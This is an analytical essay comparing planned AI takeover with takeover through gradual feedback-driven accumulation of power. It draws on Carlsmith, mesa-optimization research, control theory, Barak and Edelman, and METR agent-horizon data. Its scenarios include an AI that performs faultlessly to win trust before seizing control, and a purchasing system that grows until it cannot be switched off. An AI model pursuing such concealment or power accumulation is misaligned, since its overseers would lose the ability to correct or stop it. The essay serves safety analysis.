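# AI takeover by small feedback-driven steps compared with takeover planned in advance

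## The two routes to power and the terms needed to compare them

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control that humans can no longer take back. Much of the classic writing in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, describes a planned takeover, in which a very capable system has an aim, predicts that humans could get in its way, and works out how to stop them. AI systems could perhaps also gain control without a plan, through a long series of useful actions that each brought them a little more authority. Researchers disagree about whether this is a real possibility or whether takeover would require foresight at some point. The answer matters because a developer who looks only for hidden plans would miss a system that was gaining control without one.

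Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise the company's profit over ten years. Before acting, the system works out that its owners might one day switch it off, that controlling their computers, money and communications would prevent this, and that it could gain that control before anyone objected by taking certain steps in order. The plan depends on the owners' trust, so the system does its job faultlessly for months. It then carries out the plan, and by the time the owners understand what it has done, they cannot undo it.

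Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to buy supplies. Orders arrive sooner when the system has more computing time, so managers grant it more. Waiting for signatures causes delays, so they let it approve payments up to a limit, and later they raise the limit. Other hospitals adopt the system, then a health ministry, then railways and electricity suppliers. After fifty such changes, it controls what a large part of the country buys, the clerks who once did the work have gone, and nobody can switch it off without stopping hospitals and trains. The system requested more of whatever had sped up the last orders, without ever predicting where the changes were leading.

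Both systems end up with power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals through money, computing resources, access, influence or freedom from being stopped. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses the word in much the same way, for the kind of thing that helps many different agents with many different objectives. Each request by the hospital buyer is a locally rewarded step, meaning that it is rewarded soon after the system takes it, whatever it contributes later. Letting the last clerk go was an irreversible step, meaning that nobody can restore the earlier situation and try again.

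### Feedback and look-ahead

Control engineers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop behaviour. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance and carried out without adjusting to what happens along the way. A heater on a timer follows such a plan, running for an hour every morning whatever the weather. In closed-loop behaviour, each action depends on the observed results of earlier ones. A heater with a thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has set, and switches on or off accordingly, so unlike the timer, it responds if someone leaves a window open.

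Look-ahead is the number of steps into the future that a system predicts when it chooses an action. It can be short or long, with or without feedback. A thermostat, for example, constantly corrects itself but predicts nothing. The ten-year planner therefore does not necessarily belong with the timer, nor the hospital buyer with the thermostat.

| | Little or no look-ahead | Long look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
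| Open loop | A heater on a timer | A robot arm that computes two hundred movements in a simulator, then makes them with its sensors off |
| Closed loop | A heater with a thermostat | A chess program that searches many moves deep, sees the reply, and searches again |

Living things can also achieve a lot with feedback alone. The psychologist Staddon describes how a maggot escapes light by swinging its head from side to side, comparing the brightness, and crawling towards the darker side. Experimenters can fool it by switching on an overhead lamp whenever it turns one way and switching it off whenever it turns the other. The maggot then crawls in the direction it turned when the lamp was off, even though it is no darker there.

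The standard artificial example of a control process is a heat-seeking missile, which Demski uses in *Selection vs Control*. The missile steers by its sensors and can travel only one path. In selection, by contrast, a system goes through a number of possibilities and picks one. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, gives the example of a builder who compares several blueprints in his head and builds only the best house. Comparing them takes little effort because he does it before acting in the world.

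A good planner plans ahead and also adjusts to feedback. MuZero, a program that learns a model of chess, Go, shogi or an Atari game and uses it to plan, counts as a planner for Carlsmith, and it also takes in each new position before it moves. The profit-maximising system would have good reason to do the same, since small errors compound over a long fixed plan. The claim that events would upset any fixed plan is therefore no objection to planned takeover, because a capable planner would notice and replan. The dispute is between closed-loop systems that predict far ahead and those that do not.

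### Three horizons

"Short-horizon" can describe a system's look-ahead, its reward horizon or its goal horizon, and people often conflate these when arguing about takeover. Look-ahead is how far into the future the system considers when it chooses an action. The reward horizon is the span of later results that counts towards the reward for an action. In training, this is usually the episode, meaning one attempt at a task from start to finish. The goal horizon is how far in the future the outcomes the system is trying to bring about would occur.

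A system's reward horizon, look-ahead and goal horizon can easily differ. Suppose a chess network learned only from wins and losses and now picks each move without searching through future moves. Its reward horizon was a whole game, but it has no look-ahead. It may instead have a value function, a learned estimate of how much future reward to expect from a given position, which can replace calculation when the position is of a familiar kind. A trading program might forecast prices a year ahead to make a profit this afternoon, so that its look-ahead far exceeds its goal horizon.

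The mismatch that matters most for safety is a goal horizon longer than the reward horizon. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith suggests that this could arise by accident if a system acquired an interpretation of "harmlessness" that includes minimising harm in the distant future. Training episodes would not have to last that long for this to happen. So if we know that developers trained an agent on one-hour tasks, we know its reward horizon but not its other two horizons.

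### What a capable system has to know

Foresight means predicting the consequences of an action before taking it, even if the action has never been tried. It requires a world model, which here means an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to video generators, and notes that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can count as implicitly containing a model.

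One might suppose that a system which gains power step by step simply has no world model. If it is good at many things, that is probably false. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals, some to achieve in order and some as alternatives. A maintenance robot, for instance, may either carry out a repair in several steps or find an engineer. The agent need not be perfect, but on every such goal its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance by at most a fraction δ. Anyone who can set goals for such an agent and watch what it does can then reconstruct how its environment works. Faced with two incompatible sub-goals, the agent reveals by its first action which one it has the better chance of achieving, and a series of such choices narrows down the probabilities. If P is the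 true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reconstructed figure is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and goals made of 51 sub-goals, the method estimates a 50% probability to within ten percentage points, and the error shrinks as the number of sub-goals grows. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error was also low for agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

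By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour. Such an agent therefore does not need a world model. The hospital buyer falls between these cases. Each request is rewarded soon, but filling an order takes many steps, and a system that does this well across many kinds of order must have learned a good deal about which actions lead to which results.

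Two features of the theorem limit what it implies about takeover. First, it shows that the agent's policy contains the knowledge, but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan. Second, it permits large errors for rare events. With the same perfect agent and 51 sub-goals, the estimated probability of an event whose true probability is one per cent may be off by about two percentage points, twice the probability itself. The events by which a society loses control of its machines are presumably rare, so a competent system could know its everyday work thoroughly and still be unable to predict usefully where that work leads. A system could also have such a prediction and never use it. The two routes differ in whether a prediction of takeover influences the choice of actions.

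### The argument from novelty to foresight

One long-running worry is about learned optimizers, trained networks that search for actions serving a goal of their own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is itself a search over a network's settings, and it may produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, analysed the inner workings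 of one network and presented it as an example of a mesa-optimizer.

Internal search is a concern largely because it can handle new situations. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, which carry out routines that evolution selected, with humans, whose brains optimise. Humans could therefore build computers, though nothing in their evolutionary past had prepared them to. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of the same work on when systems that search internally arise, argues that rules of thumb fixed in training have to hold in whatever situation comes up later, whereas a system that searches can work out the best action for a new situation on the spot.

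Training strengthens actions that earned reward, and no training run has ever contained a successful takeover, so none has rewarded one. According to this argument, a system that took over must therefore have predicted what the unfamiliar action would bring about and chosen it for that reason. A system that chooses untried actions by their predicted outcomes is searching. If only systems that search could take over, then checking for internal search, or preventing it, would deal with the danger.

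The weak point is the phrase "the unfamiliar action", because the hospital story doesn't contain one. The thirty-seventh request for a higher spending limit looks much like the thirty-sixth, and the system made it because the thirty-sixth worked. Only the total is new, and nobody had to choose it. In a passage that *Without Miracles* quotes, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner similarly attributed apparent purpose in human conduct to later selection by reinforcement rather than to a prior intention or plan. His account could describe a machine that people train by reward, even if one doesn't accept it as a theory of people.

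Still, the system's circumstances have to stay familiar. A system that handles a country's purchasing faces circumstances that no training run covered, and people who begin to resist it will create more of them. Rules learned from ordering bandages may stop working at that point. Barnett and Hubinger argued over a version of this problem. In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett describes a lunar lander that saw only red landing pads in training. It learns a few if-then rules, such as firing the thrusters one way if red ground lies to the left and another way if it lies directly below. On a moon with a blue pad and a red crater, it flies competently into the crater. Barnett thinks a much larger collection of such rules could become highly competent in the real world, especially if some rules call subroutines that prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris.

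Hubinger replied in the comments on the post that abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seem to need optimisation, though he said he was pretty uncertain. Another reader pointed out that finding the fastest route to Paris is a search, and asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of rules work equally well. Barnett answered that the search in his example is only a tool, and that the fault lies in the outer rules for when to use it.

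I think Barnett's example succeeds on the narrow point, and it carries over to the hospital buyer, which could skilfully plan every delivery weeks ahead without making any prediction about its own growing authority. The toy lander example is not enough to establish whether such a system could get all the way to takeover. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent and unsafe optimisation that worries them. Their definition also deliberately excludes missiles and thermostats, which is why Demski declines to reserve the word "optimization" for selection. A safety check based on the narrower definition would pass a system that steers itself, correction by correction, towards more resources.

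### Carlsmith's conditions for takeover-seeking

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out in detail what the planned route involves. It stipulates that an AI system counts as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. Four conditions concern planning. First, the system must be able to search over plans, choose among them by some criteria and execute them. Second, its behaviour in the case at hand must result from such planning, since a language model may be able to plan and yet produce a given piece of text without doing so. Third, its later conduct must be coherent enough to carry the plan through. Fourth, its search must include a plan that involves taking over, which a planner may never consider, just as a person going out for coffee does not normally consider taking over the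 world to make sure of getting it.

The system must also care, at least in part, about outcomes in the world. Its goal horizon, which is how far into the future its concern extends, must be long enough for the takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to be useful. If a system only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes, a takeover that needs longer than that doesn't help it. Finally, the system must judge takeover to be better than its best alternative, after weighing the chance of success, the consequences of failure and any aversion to what it would have to do along the way.

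Carlsmith considers the time condition a weak point in the classic arguments, since it is unclear how long a horizon a takeover requires. In the 2025 essay he adds that many of the tasks people want from AI have horizons too short to encourage large-scale acquisition of resources. For example, a system with a coding task due in ten minutes would benefit from extra computing power but might not have time to get it. Some tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, do have long enough horizons.

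That example also shows when the time condition fails to prevent power-seeking. If the extra computing power takes two minutes to obtain, a ten-minute horizon is long enough to make it worth having. The next task also has a ten-minute horizon, which may make a little more computing power worth having. Carlsmith says that the required horizon depends on how fast a system can get and use the power, and that his framework also covers more modest kinds of power-seeking. A system whose horizon is too short for a takeover that takes years can therefore still make fifty small acquisitions that each meet the time condition.

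An AI may gain some power without even that much seeking, as when the hospital managers offered several of the fifty changes unasked. This doesn't make Carlsmith's stipulation wrong, since he was defining an attempt, and a system that never predicts takeover is not attempting one. But it does mean that a takeover could be under way when no AI is trying to take over. A takeover also doesn't have to be violent or illegal. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett wrote that AIs which lawfully gathered almost all the wealth over time would be much better than violent ones, and not very bad in themselves. His view is about how much the outcome matters, and the outcome is still a takeover if humans cannot take back control.

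Carlsmith concentrated on systems that seek power because, he argued in the 2021 report, a system that does not can only do harm within the limits of the power it already has. He added that such a system will not resist when people try to stop it, so it is hard to see why they would fail to notice and correct the problem. The argument is good for a system whose powers stay fixed. In the hospital case, however, each new grant of power widens the limits. The same happens in any accumulative risk, which builds up from changes too small to alarm anyone individually. The buyer could also stay on without resisting, if switching it off would stop the trains.

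He also allows for a mixture of the two routes. In a footnote to the 2024 framework, he concedes that some takeovers may start with AI systems that merely want somewhat more freedom or resources, or better odds of survival, and notes that much human power-seeking has this form. But he expects the systems to aim at takeover directly at some point. If he is right, a system could gain most of its power by following feedback and need foresight only for the last stage, when it would already have the money, access and trust that a planner starting from nothing would have to plan how to get.

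## Why long fixed plans fail and what feedback repairs

To gain control, with or without a plan, an AI system would have to get through many steps, and some of them would go wrong. Suppose a plan has fifty steps, each works 95% of the time, and a single failure ruins the plan. A system that carried out the steps without checking the results would have a 0.95^50 chance of success, or about 7.7%.

If the system can check the result of each step and try it up to three times, a step fails for good only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The chance of completing all fifty steps rises to 99.4%. This improvement requires no more skill or foresight, and adds fewer than three attempts on average over the whole plan. To do as well without checking, the system would have to fail 400 times less often at each step.

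The 99.4% figure assumes that errors are independent, so a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, that the system notices every failure, and that retrying has no downside. These assumptions are generous, and relaxing any one of them lowers the figure, in some cases drastically.

| Fifty steps, each attempt failing 5% of the time | Chance of completing all fifty |
|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 7.7% |
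| Up to three attempts, and the system notices every failure | 99.4% |
| The same, but each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that someone stops the system | 77% |
| The same as the second row, but one failure in five escapes notice | 59% |
| The same as the second row, but half of all first failures come from a misunderstanding that every retry repeats | 28% |

An unnoticed failure spoils whatever depends on it. A failure that ends the attempt has the same effect, so the chance is also 59% if one failure in five is final. Retries help least when the system has misunderstood something. For example, a purchasing system that has misread a dosage table will order the wrong strength again each time it retries.

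Assuming that the steps fail independently can also make a fixed plan look worse than it is. If all fifty steps depend on one belief, such as that nobody reads the payment records, they will tend to all succeed or all fail. If they always did, the whole plan would work 95% of the time, as often as any single step. A plan's length matters less than the number of separate ways it can go wrong.

The hospital buyer described earlier fits the favourable assumptions rather well. When managers refuse it a higher spending limit, the refusal is clear, does it little harm and leaves it free to ask again after the next late delivery. The profit-maximising planner fits them less well, because it depends on its owners' trust and might not find out that it has lost that trust until they switch it off.

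### What it is worth to observe the results

The advantage of feedback doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Stochastic control is the branch of mathematics concerned with steering systems that are subject to chance, and it has a general result about this. A closed-loop policy may use everything the controller has observed so far, but it may also ignore the observations and work through a fixed list. Every open-loop plan is therefore also one of the available closed-loop policies, and the best member of a larger collection cannot be worse than the best member of a smaller one. If C is the total cost of a run and E[C] its average, then

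lowest E[C] over closed-loop policies ≤ lowest E[C] over fixed sequences of actions

A ship is on a fifty-hour crossing, and each hour a current pushes it one mile to the left or right at random. If the captain sets a heading and never adjusts it, the pushes partly cancel, and the ship typically ends up about seven miles off course (the square root of fifty). If the captain takes a bearing every hour and steers back, only the last push remains uncorrected, and the ship ends up one mile off. To do this, the captain doesn't need to forecast the current or plan more than an hour ahead.

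If there were no current, or if both captains knew exactly what it would do, they would arrive at the same point. *Time-Inconsistent Mean-Field Stochastic LQ Problem* (2016) explains why. In a problem without randomness, the starting state and the time determine every later state, so a rule that responds to the state is equivalent to a schedule written in advance. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) points out that with randomness, a fixed list of decisions no longer leads to a single path. Feedback also has no advantage if the observations are worthless, as they would be for a captain with a broken compass.

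One standard case makes it possible to see exactly where the loss comes from. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) considers a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the action and some random noise. Write m for the average state, u for the action, and A and B for the weights. The average and the spread (the covariance) then develop separately:

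m(t+1) = A m(t) + B u(t)

Cov(x(t+1)) = A Cov(x(t)) Aᵀ + Σ

Here Σ is the spread that the noise adds at each step. The action appears in the first equation but not the second, so someone who fixes the actions beforehand can move the average wherever they like but can't change the spread. The best fixed plan uses the same formula for choosing actions as a policy with feedback, but it applies the formula to the states predicted before the start, while the feedback policy applies it to an estimate updated with each new observation.

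The information that feedback supplies limits how much it can help. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves such a limit using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each bit of information a controller gathers can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best open-loop control, which uses no feedback, would remove. Suppose a machine could be in any of eight equally likely conditions, and the best fixed action narrows these to four. A sensor that answers one yes-or-no question can at best reduce the number to two. A purchasing system that observes only whether deliveries arrive on time can correct its deliveries very well, but it learns little about the attitudes of officials in the ministry that pays for them.

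### Replanning and learning on purpose

Like the chess program mentioned earlier, a controller can carry out just the first action of its best fixed plan, look at the result and plan again. *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) shows that a controller that replans this way, ignoring randomness each time, falls short of the best possible policy by at most a term of order ε⁴, where ε is the size of the random disturbances. When disturbances are small, halving them makes the shortfall roughly sixteen times smaller. The controller doesn't have to prepare a response to every possible disturbance, because it can wait to see which one happens.

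Replanning of this kind does not take future learning into account. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, distinguish a controller that uses only past measurements from one that also considers what it will be able to measure later. They call only the second kind "closed-loop", which is a narrower use of the term than the one here. Anticipating later measurements gives a controller a reason to probe, which means taking an action partly to find out how the system responds. It also gives a reason for caution, since a large action whose effect is uncertain can do a lot of harm. Bar-Shalom and Tse credit Feldbaum, Aoki and Dreyfus with earlier examples in which anticipating future observations improved control.

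Their own test is small enough to follow in full. A controller has two turns to keep a quantity x near zero, and x develops according to

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + c + noise

The controller knows a and c but not b, the strength of its own influence. It is penalized for the distance of x from zero and for the effort it uses. Bar-Shalom and Tse ran 10,000 simulations for each of several methods under seven sets of conditions. One method replanned at every turn without anticipating any learning. Its average penalty was within 5% of the best achievable in six of the seven cases, and within 0.5% in five of those six. Their more elaborate method, which did anticipate learning, was often slightly worse than simple replanning.

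In the remaining case, the controller's initial estimate of b was zero. A push seemed as likely to move x up as down, and therefore useless on average. Four of the five methods did nothing on the first turn, so they learned nothing about b, and their average cost was 24.1. One of the four, Chow's, also took future observations into account, so anticipating them was not enough by itself. Only Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method pushed on the first turn, observed the response and used it on the second, which reduced the cost to 18.7. The best achievable was 17.6.

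In the other six cases the controllers pushed for ordinary reasons and discovered b as they went along, which Bar-Shalom and Tse call accidental learning. A system that takes locally rewarded steps can learn this way as long as it can see the effects of its actions in its everyday work. It gets stuck when the information it needs would come only from an action with no apparent benefit. Random variation, which is normally part of training by trial and error, could get it unstuck, since any push would have revealed something about b. But random variation wastes effort on useless pushes, whereas a system with foresight can choose the informative ones.

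In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse proposed a general rule for when a controller can safely act on its best estimate as though it were certain. Their influential theorem connected this with whether the controller's actions affect its later uncertainty. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) presented a counterexample to the theorem and a relaxed condition. So researchers were still correcting the rule nearly half a century later, even for well-defined mathematical systems.

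### Does chaos protect humans from a better strategist?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that seeing much further ahead than its human opponents would help an AI system little, even if it also used feedback as well as anyone. They expect AI to surpass people in hacking, engineering and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a system with goals spanning years. But they doubt that such a system would have a decisive advantage in strategy.

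Barak and Edelman argue that the world is chaotic, in the loose sense that small differences now lead to large and unpredictable differences later. An elaborate weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its longer-range forecasts drift towards the seasonal average, which anybody can look up. Barak and Edelman expect the same of economies and political contests, so that beyond some horizon a brilliant forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. Superior intelligence would then help most over intermediate horizons, in work such as engineering, law and medicine. An AI attempting a takeover would therefore face humans who already had excellent AI systems for that work, and would have to defeat them through long-range planning, where its own advantage would be small.

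Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above it, though they earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information rapidly were the key to leadership, leaders ought to come from the top 0.1% of scores. This is weak evidence. One critic pointed out that if getting a job also depends on charisma, luck or anything else, selection for those things lowers the average test score of the people who get it, even if intelligence helps at every level. And we can learn little about abilities far outside the human range from scores within it.

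A more fundamental objection concerns the comparison with weather. Weather forecasts lose their value because the atmosphere keeps returning to the same range of conditions, so today's temperature barely changes the probabilities for a day next year. Mathematicians call this settling into a stationary distribution, and a critic of the essay argued that it typically requires a system whose possible states are bounded. Wealth and technology have no such bound on the scale that matters here, and economic growth has so far not settled down. An early lead in resources could therefore persist or grow, even if nobody could predict the events along the way. For example, savings that grow by 2% a month more than triple in five years, whether or not the saver can forecast the share price on any particular day.

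A reply defending the essay divided the future into a trend and a chaotic part. The trend can keep rising, but a fairly simple rule captures it best. The chaotic part amounts to noise over the long run. On this view, the critic is right that the world doesn't return to an average, but a more powerful mind still gains little because the simple rule is already the best one.

That answer may save the claim about intelligence, but it makes the claim less reassuring. If the predictable part of the distant future follows a simple rule, such as "more computing power is usually useful", a system needs very little foresight to benefit from it. The hospital buyer could follow that rule without knowing why it works, because it would already have learned the rule from past rewards. Chaos makes it hard to predict which ministry will adopt the system in seven years, but the system only has to be available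 when one does.

Another commentator similarly argued that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would presumably base a takeover on simple, short plans in areas where it was better than people, such as engineering. Barak and Edelman can partly answer this, since they expect humans with short-term AI systems to defend those same areas well, for instance by extending the range of software that is mathematically proved secure. The dispute then depends on whether short-term skill helps attackers or defenders more, and chaos is irrelevant to that question. A reader of their blog also observed that Barak and Edelman would have to show that no long strategy works, because an AI needs only one.

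Their boundary between short-term and long-term work is also rather unclear. Another reader objected that science contains very long programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof. Conversely, many companies care mainly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. People may be able to achieve a goal that takes decades through pieces of work that they can check one at a time.

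Barak and Edelman imagine two ways of using AI to run a company, the first of which resembles the step-by-step route. In the first, an AI adviser suggests individual decisions and explains how each would improve some measure the managers understand, such as revenue or market share. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy too intricate to explain, like a chess sacrifice that makes sense only after working through an enormous number of variations. This strategy is not "greedy", meaning that its steps don't all make progress on a measurable goal. The managers would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think that such strategies would rarely work and that sensible boards would refuse them.

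Both points are plausible, but neither applies to the hospital buyer. Each of its fifty changes was greedy in this sense. Orders arrived sooner, and the managers could measure the improvement and would have been right to say that the change had worked. The buyer also matched the adviser in the thought experiment, which Barak and Edelman consider the safer of the two arrangements. One commentator on the essay asked how easily a human with an AI adviser might turn into an AI with a human attached. The thought experiment doesn't answer this, because it assumes that humans keep making the final decision. A manager who has approved 2,000 good recommendations in a row may still have the formal authority to decide but no longer exercise any judgment.

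Barak and Edelman also say that a system built with short-term goals cannot have the goal of taking over the world. (Another of their critics disputes that short-term training would keep goals short, but that is a question about training.) Even if they are right, a system without that goal could still end up taking over. Their argument is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI wins through a very long and intricate plan, because such a plan depends on the kind of prediction that chaos makes unreliable. The step-by-step route doesn't require that kind of prediction.

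### How long current AI agents can keep going

A system on either route must be able to complete long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this ability with a time horizon, which is its estimate of the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The length of a task is the time skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

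Sixteen hours is how long the work would take a person, and the model may need much less time or much more. The trend is steep, but nobody has precisely measured its latest stretch. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it found a modelling error, and correcting it lowered the January values for recent models by up to 20%. In June it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. A day's work on a well-defined task is also still short-term by Barak and Edelman's standard, under which long-term means years of work among large numbers of people who react.

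A 50% horizon also says little about reliability. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's earlier data well. For every minute that a task would take a person, an agent has the same fixed chance of failing. Success then falls off exponentially, as radioactive material decays, and each agent has a half-life. If T is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is

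P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

On Ord's model, an agent with a half-life of 16 hours would complete a five-hour task about 80% of the time, but it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. It would complete a 160-hour project about once in a thousand attempts. The arithmetic is the same as in the fifty-step example, except that agents in these tests can see error messages and try again. The constant failure rate therefore describes the failures that remain after they have corrected what they could.

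Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many parts and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He also noted that people's success appeared to fall more slowly on longer tasks than his model would predict, possibly because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes. If so, better error correction could let an agent complete much longer tasks even if its planning did not improve. Ord said that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task, and the agents he studied are now well behind the best.

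*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how well language models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. The models were given the plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. Small improvements in accuracy at each step greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. A model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9% this rises to 693 steps. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step.

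The models also became less accurate as the task went on, partly because they saw their own earlier answers. When Sinha and colleagues altered this record to include more mistakes, the models made more mistakes on the next step. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason at length before answering largely did. The control theorem guarantees only that the best closed-loop policy will do at least as well as the best fixed plan. A real system may use its observations badly. Feedback corrects its errors only if it tries to fix them rather than imitate them, and these models would sometimes have done better without seeing their earlier answers.

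Participants in one online discussion disagreed about how the first AI systems capable of a dangerous takeover attempt would plan. One compared them to chess programs, which seem to switch aims with every move, while human players stick to one or two lines of attack. This participant argued that human armies need a simple strategy because thousands of people have to coordinate around it, whereas an AI has far more working memory and might pursue a thousand plans at once. Another replied that this assumes planning takes little effort. Language-model agents are particularly poor at medium-term planning and at recovering when a plan goes wrong, so the earliest dangerous ones might plan less than a human would in their position. A third thought that a strong AI could run a separate plan in every country, but that weaker ones will exist first and will probably make the first attempts.

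Sinha and colleagues' results give the second participant some support, at least for 2025 models that answered without reasoning first. Models have since managed longer horizons, so the weakness may not be permanent. The suggestion of many plans still deserves attention, because enough poor plans can make at least one success likely, even without feedback. Twenty independent plans that each have a 7.7% chance of success have an 80% chance of producing at least one that works. But this calculation again assumes that the plans are independent, and they may not be. A failed attempt in one country may alert the other nineteen, and twenty copies of the same model are likely to share the same misunderstandings.

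## When a short look ahead is enough

Feedback corrects a mistake only after it has happened, so most capable systems also predict at least a little. How far ahead they need to look depends on the task. Looking a few steps ahead works almost as well as looking all the way to the end in some very long tasks, but there are also short tasks that require the full look ahead.

### Predict, act, look again

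The replanning described earlier is known in engineering as receding-horizon control, or model predictive control. Before each action, the controller observes the state, predicts the next k steps and works out the best actions for them, but it carries out only the first. Engineers use it to control robots, power systems and data-centre cooling.

Suppose the captain on the fifty-hour crossing receives an exact forecast of the current for the next k hours. Steering hard burns fuel, so it pays to begin correcting for a strong push before it arrives. A captain with a forecast for the whole crossing could spread the corrections perfectly. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, worked out how much a controller loses by seeing only k steps ahead. They considered linear systems like the one described earlier, in which a disturbance, such as the push of the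 current, affects the state at each step. At each step the controller pays a cost that rises with the square of its distance from the target and the square of its effort. Its regret is the extra cost it pays over T steps compared with a controller that knew every disturbance from the start. With k exact predictions, the regret is at most of the order of

λ^(2k) T + 1

Here λ is a number below 1 that reflects how slowly a well-steered system recovers from a disturbance. Each extra step of look-ahead multiplies the first term by λ². If k stays fixed, the regret can grow in proportion to the length of the task. It stops growing if the look-ahead increases with the logarithm of that length:

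k = log T / (2 log(1/λ))

For a task of 1,000 steps with a λ of 0.8, the first term is 1,000 with no look-ahead, about 107 with five steps, about 12 with ten and less than 1 with sixteen. Keeping the term below 1 for a task a thousand times longer would take less than twice as much look-ahead. The look-ahead required depends far more on the speed of recovery than on the length of the task.

| λ | Look-ahead for 1,000 steps | Look-ahead for 1,000,000 steps |
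|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fast recovery) | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.99 (slow recovery) | 344 | 688 |

Yu and colleagues also proved that for some systems, every controller with the same predictions needs a look-ahead of at least that order. The bound holds even if an opponent picks the worst possible disturbances within fixed limits, although the controller still sees the next k of them in advance. In a 200-step simulation of a controller following a figure-of-eight path, the regret fell exponentially as the look-ahead grew.

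A short look ahead is enough here because good steering can undo any disturbance, so preparing for one long in advance gains very little. The bound assumes that the system is stabilisable, which means that some rule for choosing actions would bring the state back to its target if the disturbances stopped. A disturbance that nobody can undo matters however far in the future it lies, and a controller would benefit from knowing about it from the beginning. In the hospital example, the effects of one late delivery are gone within weeks. The effects of a discovered takeover attempt, however, might never fade, and the bound does not cover that case.

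The assumption of exact predictions is easier to relax. In *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to inexact predictions, limits on states and actions, and nonlinear systems. They proved that while the controller is close to the best path, its next action is close to the best action, and that a history of such actions keeps it close to the path. For nonlinear systems, the proof requires that prediction errors be small and that the controller be able to steer the system.

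Inexact predictions also limit what a longer look-ahead can achieve. In the simulations of *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025), the error at each step fell exponentially with the look-ahead when the predictions were exact, but when they were wrong it fell at first and then levelled off above zero. Looking further can even make results worse. *PathBridger* (2026) presents a method for long robot tasks that generates a short path to an intermediate goal, and compares paths of 25 and 40 steps. For one version of the method, the longer path raised the score on a cube-handling task from 55.5 to 77.3, but the average across all tasks was slightly lower, at 76.0 compared with 78.3 for the shorter path. Each condition had only one training run, so the small difference in the averages may be chance.

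Some systems need a longer look-ahead even though a good controller can steer them. For example, to move a broom balanced upright on your palm to the right, you first have to move your hand left, so that the broom leans right, and then follow it. If you move right immediately, the broom tips to the left and falls. A controller that looks only an instant ahead and scores its actions by the position of the hand would never make that first movement to the left.

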